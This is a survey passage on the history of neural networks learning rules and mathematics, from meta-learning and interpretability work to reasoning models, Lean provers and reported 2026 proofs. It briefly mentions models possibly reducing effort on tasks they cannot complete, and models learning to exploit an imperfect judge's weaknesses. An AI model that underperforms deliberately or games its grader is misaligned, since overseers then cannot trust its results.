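Lake and Baroni (2023), who had created SCAN, responded to their own earlier result and to Fodor and Pylyshyn in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They used an ordinary transformer with about 1.4 million weights and changed only the training, which used 100,000 small made-up languages instead of one. Each training episode gives the network 14 example commands with their outputs, such as "dax fep" for three red circles, and asks for the outputs of new commands in the same language. The words mean something else in the next episode, so memorizing them doesn't help, and the network has to learn how to work out meanings from the examples. Its weights stay fixed during testing.

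Lake and Baroni gave one such language to 25 people, who got 80.7 per cent of the new commands right. The network got 82.4 per cent right when it sampled its answers, and its best training run got everything right when it always gave its most probable answer. It also made some of the same kinds of mistake as people, partly because Lake and Baroni put human-like errors in its training data at about the rate people make them.

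A version of the method also cut the error rate on the "jump" test to 0.22 per cent, from 99.27 per cent for an ordinary transformer. On the SCAN test with longer outputs, however, the error rate was still 100 per cent. Lake and Baroni acknowledged that the method works only when a new episode resembles the ones in training.

In a re-test from November 2026, *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues examined how close the resemblance must be. They trained the same transformer, which got 95.2 per cent right on 200 new languages. They found that 178 of these languages used a combination of rule forms that had also occurred in training, and only one contained a rule form that had not occurred in training. They then varied the commands one feature at a time.

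- Accuracy fell from 98.4 per cent for two-word commands to 64.5 per cent for eight-word ones, although both lengths occurred in training.
- With nine words, one more than in training, it was 16.3 per cent.
- The transformer got none right when the examples showed a function word that simply outputs one of its arguments. This is simpler than any rule in training, but that form had never occurred there.
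- In commands that chain two rules, it could answer each part correctly and still fail on the whole.

The last failure is the same problem the integrator had with sums. Two of the researchers had already argued in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* that the method works only in a very narrow set-up, and these measurements support that claim. The 2023 result still refutes the claim that standard networks can't pass the "jump" test, but it doesn't provide the mechanism Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, one that rules out gaps.

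Willkomm and colleagues also rank the kinds of evidence that a network has learned the rule. High accuracy on new questions from the same source is the weakest. Consistent behaviour when the structure of the questions varies is stronger. Recovering the rule itself from the network's internal computations would be the strongest, but they did not attempt this.

### Reading an algorithm out of the weights

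Researchers have worked out how a few tiny networks get their answers. The clearest case is addition modulo 113, in which sums start again from 0 at 113, much as a clock starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a single-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It learned to do the remaining 70 per cent almost perfectly, and they worked out the method it used.

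The network turns numbers into rotations. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2, because a rotation of 270° followed by one of 150° ends at 60°, which is 2 o'clock. The algorithm does the same on a dial with 113 positions:

1. Represent each number a by the sine and cosine of its angle wa, where w is a fixed angle per unit.
2. Combine the two numbers with the school identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and the matching one for the sine.
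3. For every possible answer c, compute cos(w(a + b − c)). This is largest, at 1, when c is the correct answer.

One dial isn't enough, because neighbouring answers score almost as well. The network therefore uses several dials that turn at different speeds and adds up their scores. On the 12-hour clock, with one dial that moves one hour per unit and another that moves five, the scores for 9 + 5 are:

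| Possible answer | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow dial | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| Fast dial | 1.00 | −0.87 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| Sum | 2.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −2.00 |

The lead of the right answer over the next-best answer grows from 0.13 to 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five dials.

Hinton had also looked for meaning in weights, and found units for nationality and generation. But a person reading weights can see patterns that play no part in the computation. Nanda and colleagues guarded against this by changing the network and predicting the result. When they removed any one of the five dials from its output, the error rose sharply. When they removed everything except the five dials, the error fell by 70 per cent, so the rest had been noise. They also replaced 433 of the 512 hidden units with the simple formulas their account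 predicted, and accuracy didn't change.

Because they knew the algorithm, the researchers could follow it through training. Up to about sweep 1,400, the network memorized the training sums. From then until about sweep 9,400, the rotation algorithm gradually took over on those sums, while the error on new ones stayed high. The network then lost its memorized answers, and its accuracy on new sums rose sharply. A test on new sums at sweep 9,000 would have suggested that the network had only memorized, although most of the general method was already in place. The change depended on weight decay, which shrinks the weights throughout training and so favours a solution that works with smaller weights.

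Networks with identical scores on the same task can solve it by different methods. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes an alternative algorithm called the "pizza", which can exist alongside the "clock" in the same network. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier work had found that changing the training settings can be enough to produce a different mechanism.

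This kind of inspection took a great deal of manual work on a network with one layer and one task, where it is least necessary because anyone can check all 12,769 sums in a moment. Networks with too many possible inputs to check need inspection most, and Nanda and colleagues said that larger models would require automated methods.

### A test procedure

These experiments suggest a routine for anyone who wants to know whether a network has learned a rule.

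1. Solve every test question with an ordinary program first, to make sure that it has an answer and that the answer fits within the output the network may write.
2. Measure how well a trivial predictor does from surface features alone, such as the number of rules or the length of the question.
3. Generate a second test set by a different method that covers the same problems.
4. Take questions that the network answers correctly and make a change whose effect the rule predicts. Change a number, rename a variable or delete a needed premise.
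5. Combine solved questions into one, keeping the result within the trained length. Test greater length separately.
6. Report the results by type and length, since an average mostly reflects the commonest and easiest questions.
7. For each failure, compare the probabilities of the correct and the returned answer.
8. If the network is small enough, look for the algorithm inside it, and confirm it by removing or replacing parts.

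A network that fails any of steps 3 to 5 hasn't fully learned the rule, provided that the questions are sound. Passing them all makes it more likely that the network has learned the rule but can't prove it, because the network may still fail on the next variation.

### Current language models, and some flawed tests

*ASyMOB* (Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer, 2025) applies the fourth step to symbolic mathematics on a large scale, with 35,368 problems in integration, limits, differential equations and related topics. Most are altered versions of a smaller set of original problems, made for example by changing numbers, adding symbols or rewriting an expression in an equivalent form. Most language models did much worse after minor changes, as the integrator had. The best systems held up so much better that Shalyt and colleagues described an apparent change of regime. Running code helped the weaker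 models most. Language models solved some problems that computer algebra systems did not, and only a combination of the two could solve some others.

Researchers at Apple got more attention with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. Reasoning models are language models trained to write long chains of thought before they answer, and those tested included OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers used puzzles because models may have seen well-known mathematics problems in training. They had noticed that models scored lower on the 2025 edition of a school mathematics competition than on the 2024 edition, although people found the 2025 edition easier.

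In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The rules are the same for 3 disks as for 10, so a model that could apply them reliably should solve both. Shojaee and colleagues found that reasoning models beat ordinary ones on puzzles of medium size, but that every model's accuracy collapsed to zero beyond some size. Near that point the models wrote shorter chains of thought, which the researchers took as a sign of a basic limit.

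A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with n disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15. The models could write at most 64,000 tokens, so listing every move for 15 disks would have left fewer than two tokens per move. Failures at that size therefore don't show whether a model knows the rule. Shojaee and colleagues pointed out that the models were well below the limit when their accuracy collapsed, so length can't directly explain the failures on smaller stacks. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes the models' shorter chains of thought as a possible sign that they recognized a task they couldn't complete and reduced their effort.

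The River Crossing puzzle had a simpler fault. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat for four or more pairs, but with that boat the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so every model was bound to fail on those. After critics objected, the researchers limited their analysis to fewer than six pairs. A short search program would have found the fault before the models were tested.

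## What large language models took from this work

The reasoning models that Shojaee and colleagues tested on puzzles learned to write their chains of thought by practising on problems whose answers a program can check. Both the written steps and the practice have counterparts in the earlier work, but similarity alone doesn't show influence. Better evidence is a citation, a person who worked on both, or a statement by the researchers about what they were copying. By that standard, some of the early methods clearly influenced later ones, while others only resemble them.

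### Writing the steps down

Saxton and colleagues suggested in 2019 that their networks failed on mixed arithmetic partly because they could not write down intermediate values. In *Show Your Work* (2021), Nye and colleagues gave language models a place to write these values, which they called a scratchpad.

Addition shows why writing out intermediate steps helps. The sum 4789 + 5210 is 9999, while 4789 + 5211 is 10000. Changing the last digit of the question changes every digit of the answer, including the one a language model writes first. A model that writes only the answer has to work out all the carries in a fixed number of layers before it writes anything. If it writes out the school method, it needs only one column of digits and the carry from the line above to produce each line.

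| Column | Carry in | Total | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 + 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 + 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 + 2 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 + 5 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The model then copies out the last carry and the four digits. A longer sum needs more lines, but each line is no harder, so the amount of computation grows with the size of the problem, which was also a goal of the Neural GPU. But each extra line is another chance to make a mistake. A model that gets 99 per cent of lines right will get a 20-line sum right only 82 per cent of the time. To get 98 per cent of those sums right, it must get 99.9 per cent of lines right.

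Nye and colleagues trained models on sums of up to eight digits and tested them on nine and ten. Above a certain size, models trained with scratchpads could extend the method to the longer sums, while those trained on answers alone could not. Scratchpads also raised accuracy on evaluating polynomials from 31.8 to 50.7 per cent. In the third task, the model worked out what short Python programs do by writing down each line as it ran and the values of the variables after it. Zaremba and Sutskever had set an LSTM the same task in 2014, and Nye and colleagues cite them, which documents the link to the earlier work.

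Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got a similar effect without any further training. They put eight worked examples before the question, each with its reasoning written out in ordinary English, and the model imitated the format. The score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, rose from 18 to 57 per cent on a set of school word problems.

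Two controls help explain the gain. When the model wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning, it did about as well as with no reasoning at all, so extra time alone was not the cause. The benefit also disappeared when the model wrote the reasoning after the answer, so the worked examples were not just reminding it of relevant facts.

One test in "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" resembles the symbolic tasks of earlier decades. The model had to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". The worked examples all had two words. On names of four words, PaLM got 63 per cent right when it wrote out the steps and none when it didn't. This is a good result given the shorter examples, but a person who understood the rule would make far fewer mistakes.

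Chain of thought has more mixed origins than the scratchpad. Wei and colleagues cite a 2017 DeepMind project that trained a network to write explanations for algebra problems, along with systems that translate word problems into formal expressions. But users of GPT-3 had also found by trial and error that it did better at mathematics when they asked for the steps, and Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell described this in a 2021 paper on prompting. Users didn't need to know the history of symbolic reasoning to discover this. The method worked because GPT-3 had been trained on a vast amount of text in which people explain their reasoning.

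### Practising on problems with checkable answers

GPT-f, the Metamath prover of Polu and Sutskever, had improved by training on proofs it had found itself. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022), Polu, Sutskever and four others moved the method to Lean, a newer proof system with a much larger community, and no longer required the practice theorems to have known proofs. They gave the prover statements of varied difficulty, including 327 competition and textbook problems they had translated by hand. It proved the easy ones first, trained on those proofs, and then proved some that it could not prove before. With the same amount of computing, alternating between search and training worked far better than searching alone.

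The new model also used a different value function. GPT-f had estimated whether a goal could be proved, while the new model estimated how long the proof would be, which lets the search favor short routes when several look provable.

Guillaume Lample, who had built the integrator with Charton, led a team at Meta that published *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022). Trained on human proofs, its prover handled 65.4 per cent of a held-out set of Metamath theorems, compared with 56.5 for GPT-f. After practising on the statements of the unproved test theorems, without seeing their proofs, it reached 82.6 per cent. The checker accepted only valid proofs, so the higher score is legitimate, but it measures how well the system can prove a known list of theorems, not how well it would do on new ones.

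In the same year, Zelikman and colleagues applied the idea to ordinary language in *STaR*, citing expert iteration as an inspiration. Their model wrote a chain of thought for each question, a program compared the final answer with the known one, and the model trained on the chains that ended correctly. The program doesn't check the reasoning itself, so a model can learn from a chain that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

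OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first widely used model built around this kind of training. OpenAI said it used large-scale reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a reward, to teach the model to use its chain of thought. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high school students, o1 averaged 74 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI published almost nothing about the method.

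OpenAI's published list of contributors to o1 includes several people who had worked on the early methods. Among the project's leaders were Wojciech Zaremba, who had trained networks to run programs, and Łukasz Kaiser, who had designed the Neural GPU. The "foundational contributors" included Ilya Sutskever, who had worked on both of those projects and on GPT-f; Daniel Selsam, who had built NeuroSAT; and Jason Wei, the lead researcher on chain of thought. The list doesn't show which ideas they brought with them, but it is the best single piece of evidence that the early work was connected to what followed.

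The method became public in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek described its model R1. One version, R1-Zero, started from a model pretrained on text and learned only by practice. Simple programs checked its final answers against known ones or ran its code against tests, and it earned a reward for correct results, plus a small extra reward for using the right format. R1-Zero's accuracy on the same competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent during training.

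The training works on groups of attempts at the same question:

1. The model writes several complete answers, and a program gives each a reward.
2. The procedure subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its spread (the standard deviation).
3. It adjusts the weights to make the answers with positive scores more probable and those with negative scores less probable.

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the spread is 0.43, so each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The practice questions therefore have to be neither too easy nor too hard for the model at that moment, which is why a varied set of statements mattered so much to Polu and his colleagues.

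GPT-f learned from its failures only through its value function, whereas R1's method has no value function and learns from failures directly. DeepSeek reports that it also tried guiding the writing of answers with a tree search and a learned value model, an approach inspired by the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero. It says this failed because there are far more possible continuations than in a board game and because an accurate value model for half-finished answers is very hard to train.

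R1 and the provers of 2018 to 2022 were both trained by practice against an automatic check. The link between them is probably indirect, since Kaliszyk and colleagues, Lample's team and DeepSeek all borrowed from the same game-playing programs.

### Provers that write Lean

The influence of this work is easiest to trace in formal proving, because later systems cite GPT-f and its successors and compete on the same tests. The main test is miniF2F, a set of formally stated competition problems that Polu helped create. PutnamBench is harder and takes its problems from a mathematics competition for university students.

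Google DeepMind's AlphaProof has the design closest to that of the early provers. Its network reads the current Lean goal and suggests the next step, as GPT-f did, and a tree search modelled on AlphaZero's decides what to explore. AlphaProof also estimates how many steps remain, like the 2022 prover. When a step leaves several goals, it judges the step by the hardest of them, much as Goller rated a path by its worst state. This resemblance is not evidence of influence, because anyone who needs every goal proved will arrive at the same idea.

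The practice material was new. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary English into Lean, writing many versions of each, for a total of about 80 million statements. Many of the translations were inaccurate, but the prover could still practise on them. For the hardest competition questions, AlphaProof also generated variants of each question and trained on them for days before trying again.

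In DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025), a general language model writes a proof plan in English and turns it into a Lean outline with gaps, which a smaller prover fills in. The completed proofs, combined with the English reasoning behind them, become training data for the final model. That model is then trained further on whether the proof checker accepts its proofs, and it writes whole proofs without a step-by-step search.

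ByteDance's prover, described in *Seed-Prover* (2025), also receives a reward of 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't. Training leaves out problems that the model already proves more than a quarter of the time. The model writes lemmas, small intermediate theorems, before the main proof, so a failed attempt can still produce usable lemmas. It then revises its proof using the errors Lean reports. On one problem from the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad, the model needed 8,192 independent attempts without revision, but only the equivalent of 64 to 256 attempts with it.

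On the hardest problems, the system first proposes about 5,000 statements that might be true and tries to prove or disprove each. Over several days it collects thousands of proved facts. It then does what amounts to premise selection on this library of its own results, picking a few hundred to help with the main proof and favouring those that were hard to prove and relevant to the problem.

| Prover | What the network writes | Search at test time | Results |
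|---|---|---|---|
| Polu and colleagues, 2022 | One step | Queue of goals ordered by value | 36.6% of miniF2F |
| AlphaProof, 2024 | One step | Tree search with value function | 3 of 6 problems at the 2024 IMO |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 2025 | Whole proof | Repeated attempts | 88.9% of miniF2F, 49 of 658 on PutnamBench |
| Seed-Prover, 2025 | Lemmas, then whole proof | Revision and a pool of lemmas | Practically all of miniF2F, over 50% of PutnamBench, 5 of 6 at the 2025 IMO |

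These scores don't reflect large differences in effort. AlphaProof took up to three days on some problems, while contestants have nine hours for all six, and people translated the problems into Lean for it. Together with a separate geometry system, it earned 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Seed-Prover's five problems also include one in geometry, which a second system solved because Lean supported geometry poorly.

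Geometry systems preserve more of the early methods than anything else in the field. Ju and Dong's *AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how DeepMind's AlphaGeometry uses a symbolic program to derive every consequence of the given facts by rule. The program can't introduce a new point or line, which many proofs require, so a language model proposes one whenever the program gets stuck. Polu and Sutskever had identified the same difficulty in Metamath, where a proof may need a term that appears nowhere in the goal. AlphaGeometry's training problems came from a generator that drew random figures, derived what followed and traced back the facts needed for each conclusion, much as Lample and Charton had made integration problems by starting from the integral.

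ByteDance's version produced 230 million such problems in just over a week. It uses beam search, like the integrator. The team also trained a value model but left it out because its errors made the results worse. Rewriting the symbolic program to run about 100 times faster helped the search go deeper. A later system called HAGeo reached gold-medal level in geometry using hand-written rules to choose the new points and no neural network, so the network was convenient but not essential in this narrow domain.

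Charton also kept using the backward method. With Alberto Alfarano and Amaury Hayat, he trained a transformer to find Lyapunov functions, which prove that a physical system is stable by showing that some quantity like its energy always falls. No general method exists for finding these functions, but it is easy to start with one and construct a system that it fits. The network found new Lyapunov functions for systems that existing software could not handle. Ju and Dong point out that generating problems backwards still skews the training data, as it had for integrals, so Charton's group had to add a mechanism to keep the examples varied.

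### What the early systems did not have

GPT-f had 700 million weights, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 has 671 billion. The later provers also start from models that can already program, explain a textbook proof and follow instructions, and their designers use all of these abilities. GPT-f had general pretraining as well, but OpenAI then trained it only to prove Metamath theorems.

Large language models reason in ordinary language, whereas every system in the earlier sections either reasoned in a formal notation or showed no reasoning. According to *Seed-Prover*, models that write a long chain of thought and then a whole proof substantially outperform those that write one formal step at a time. A Lean proof has no equivalent of a sentence like "the function is probably injective, so try that first", because it records what worked and not how anyone came to try it.

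Formal language may not even be necessary for competition problems, although the Seed-Prover paper cites AlphaProof as evidence that models using it can prove things that models using natural language can't. In July 2025, the month the paper appeared, general models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind also solved five of that year's six Olympiad problems. They wrote their proofs in English within the contestants' time limit, and human graders marked them. Lean's advantage is therefore less that it makes proofs possible to find than that it makes them easy to check.

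A person can now ask one model for an integral, a proof or a letter. Earlier networks were narrower. Hinton's network learned only about two families, and each of Suda's first networks for Vampire gave no benefit or made the prover perform worse on problems from another library. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on mathematics, code and other questions with checkable answers, and used the same approach to build a general assistant.

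### Did scale do the work?

Many people in the field would say that the research in this report, including the work on recursive networks and differentiable provers, had little to do with how large language models came to reason. In their view, the transformer was designed for translation, progress came from training ever larger transformers on ever more text, and reasoning appeared when the models became large enough. Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues more generally that, over 70 years of AI research, methods that exploit growing computing power repeatedly beat methods that build in human knowledge.

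There is good evidence for this view. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, writing out the steps did not help the 8-billion-weight version of PaLM, whose score fell from 4.9 to 4.1 per cent, but the same prompts tripled the score of the largest version. No current language model has a recursive network, a rule template, a message-passing graph or a tensor product built in by its designers. Tree networks easily beat the transformer in the entailment experiments of Evans and colleagues, but large language models were built on the transformer.

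But scale can't explain all of it. R1-Zero's competition score more than quadrupled during practice, although it had the same number of weights at the end as at the start and had read no more text. Scale doubtless made this possible, since practice needs a model that already gets some answers right, but it didn't cause the gain.

Sutton's argument also fits the early provers better than it first appears. He recommends two general methods, search and learning, and expert iteration combines them. He warns against building in knowledge of the subject, and GPT-f had hardly any built in.

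General language models would probably have developed in much the same way without the provers. AlphaZero had already made practice against an automatic judge famous, and applying that method in English requires only a list of questions with answers. The provers showed, two to four years before o1, that the method works when the moves are sentences in a formal language and the judge is a program. Work on them also trained some of the people who later built the general models. The case for the provers' influence is much stronger in Lean proving itself, where the methods, tests and researchers all carry over.

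### Mathematics in late 2026

Strong general models combined with proof checkers went much further in 2026. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity (2026), theorist Lance Fortnow's blog, reported the next day that OpenAI had stated its results in full in Lean. In a rival effort, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge had Lean proofs for three results and held back a fourth because its verification had not finished.

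By October, an internal OpenAI model had also produced many papers. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection from theoretical computer science, combinatorics and neighbouring fields, lists 188 papers in 103 groups of related results. They include a proof of the unique games conjecture, a central open question about which approximate solutions computers can find quickly. Only some of the results have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warns in its notes that some of the others could have issues.

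The Riemann hypothesis, stated in 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. It implies the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to any given size can differ from a simple estimate. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude, when asked to try the problem, had failed to solve it but had proved something new about the zeros in the attempt. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution.

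On 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. They started from a method that the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov had used on a simpler, related problem. There was no conventional paper. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written.

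Nobody could read that, so mathematicians verified it in other ways. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the result a day later. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) They had to settle four things:

- whether Mathlib's formal statement really says what the Riemann hypothesis says, which experts had vetted earlier;
- whether the 17 million lines compile without errors, which dozens of people confirmed;
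- whether the theorem at the end is exactly that statement, which two independent tools compared;
- whether the proof is valid, which Lean's own checker and several others, written separately, confirmed.

The last check also guarded against a possible flaw in Lean itself that a proof could exploit. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem, as long as set theory is consistent. All the checkers ran on a plain export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not affect them.

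Individuals ran their own checks of the proof. On the day of the release, Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein (2026) reported the same results from University of Waterloo computers in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, and an independent checker there went through the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems the proof depends on.

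Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. In 2020, GPT-f had similarly found shorter versions of 23 Metamath proofs. In both cases, a checker could guarantee that the shorter proofs were still complete.

OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture came on 4 December. The conjecture said that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously, point for point in both directions, also matches it smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with the function y = x³. This function pairs off the real numbers continuously in both directions, but its inverse, the cube root, has no derivative at zero. A disproof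 of the conjecture has to rule out every possible smooth match, not just show that one continuous match isn't smooth.

The usual way to do that is with an invariant, a quantity that must be equal for any two spaces that match smoothly. OpenAI's six papers use more than one. The Lean proof uses a count of objects called monopoles to show that at least one exotic sphere exists, which is enough to refute the conjecture. It does not cover the papers' further results, such as the existence of infinitely many exotic spheres.

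The lead paper instead uses lasagna modules, which Kim Morrison developed with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. Morrison, who now works on Lean, responded in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026). Morrison was delighted that the idea succeeded but noted that this version has no Lean proof yet, and joked that it might therefore be nonsense. Morrison also started a public project to formalize it, and people are invited to send their AIs to help.

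None of these releases includes a detailed account of how the models were trained. Practice on problems with checkable answers probably played a large part, since that was the established method by 2025, but the link to the early methods can't be documented as it can for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 or Seed-Prover.

### Where there is no checker

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued that there is a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of change in society will depend more on people and organizations than on what the models can do.

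The history of these methods gives a reason to expect such a gap. From Kaliszyk's prover to R1, the training loop needs an automatic checker that uses little compute and is hard to fool. Lean meets these requirements, and a list of whole-number answers more or less does too. Deciding which conjecture is worth proving, or whether an explanation is good, can rely only on human opinion or a model trained to imitate it. A model trained against an imperfect judge will learn the judge's weaknesses along with the task.

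Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about the dangers of advanced AI, drew a much more alarming conclusion from nearly the same premise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's view that the methods should extend to "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at building AI. The two sides largely agree about where the models are strong but disagree about how much of what matters can be tested.

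Reaching a goal that a program can check may take a great deal of invention, so the range of verifiable problems is broader than it sounds. In May 2026, Ju and Dong wrote that systems that evolve programs to improve a score had succeeded mainly in "verifiable construction", the search for particular objects, and that finding ideas that unify different areas remained an unsolved problem. That position has already needed some revision, because the Riemann proof joins several areas of number theory, and the Lean and Mathlib communities spoke of the new ideas in it.

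Verifying the proof's 17 million lines took about a day, but no program can confirm that a reader understands them. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof in the style of classical number theory, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The draft of 22 November is 265 pages long. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses but doesn't yet prove any of them outright, relying on the Lean files for what is missing. Rubinstein produced the draft within two days of the proof's release, so it is hardly a fair test, and may finish the guide soon.
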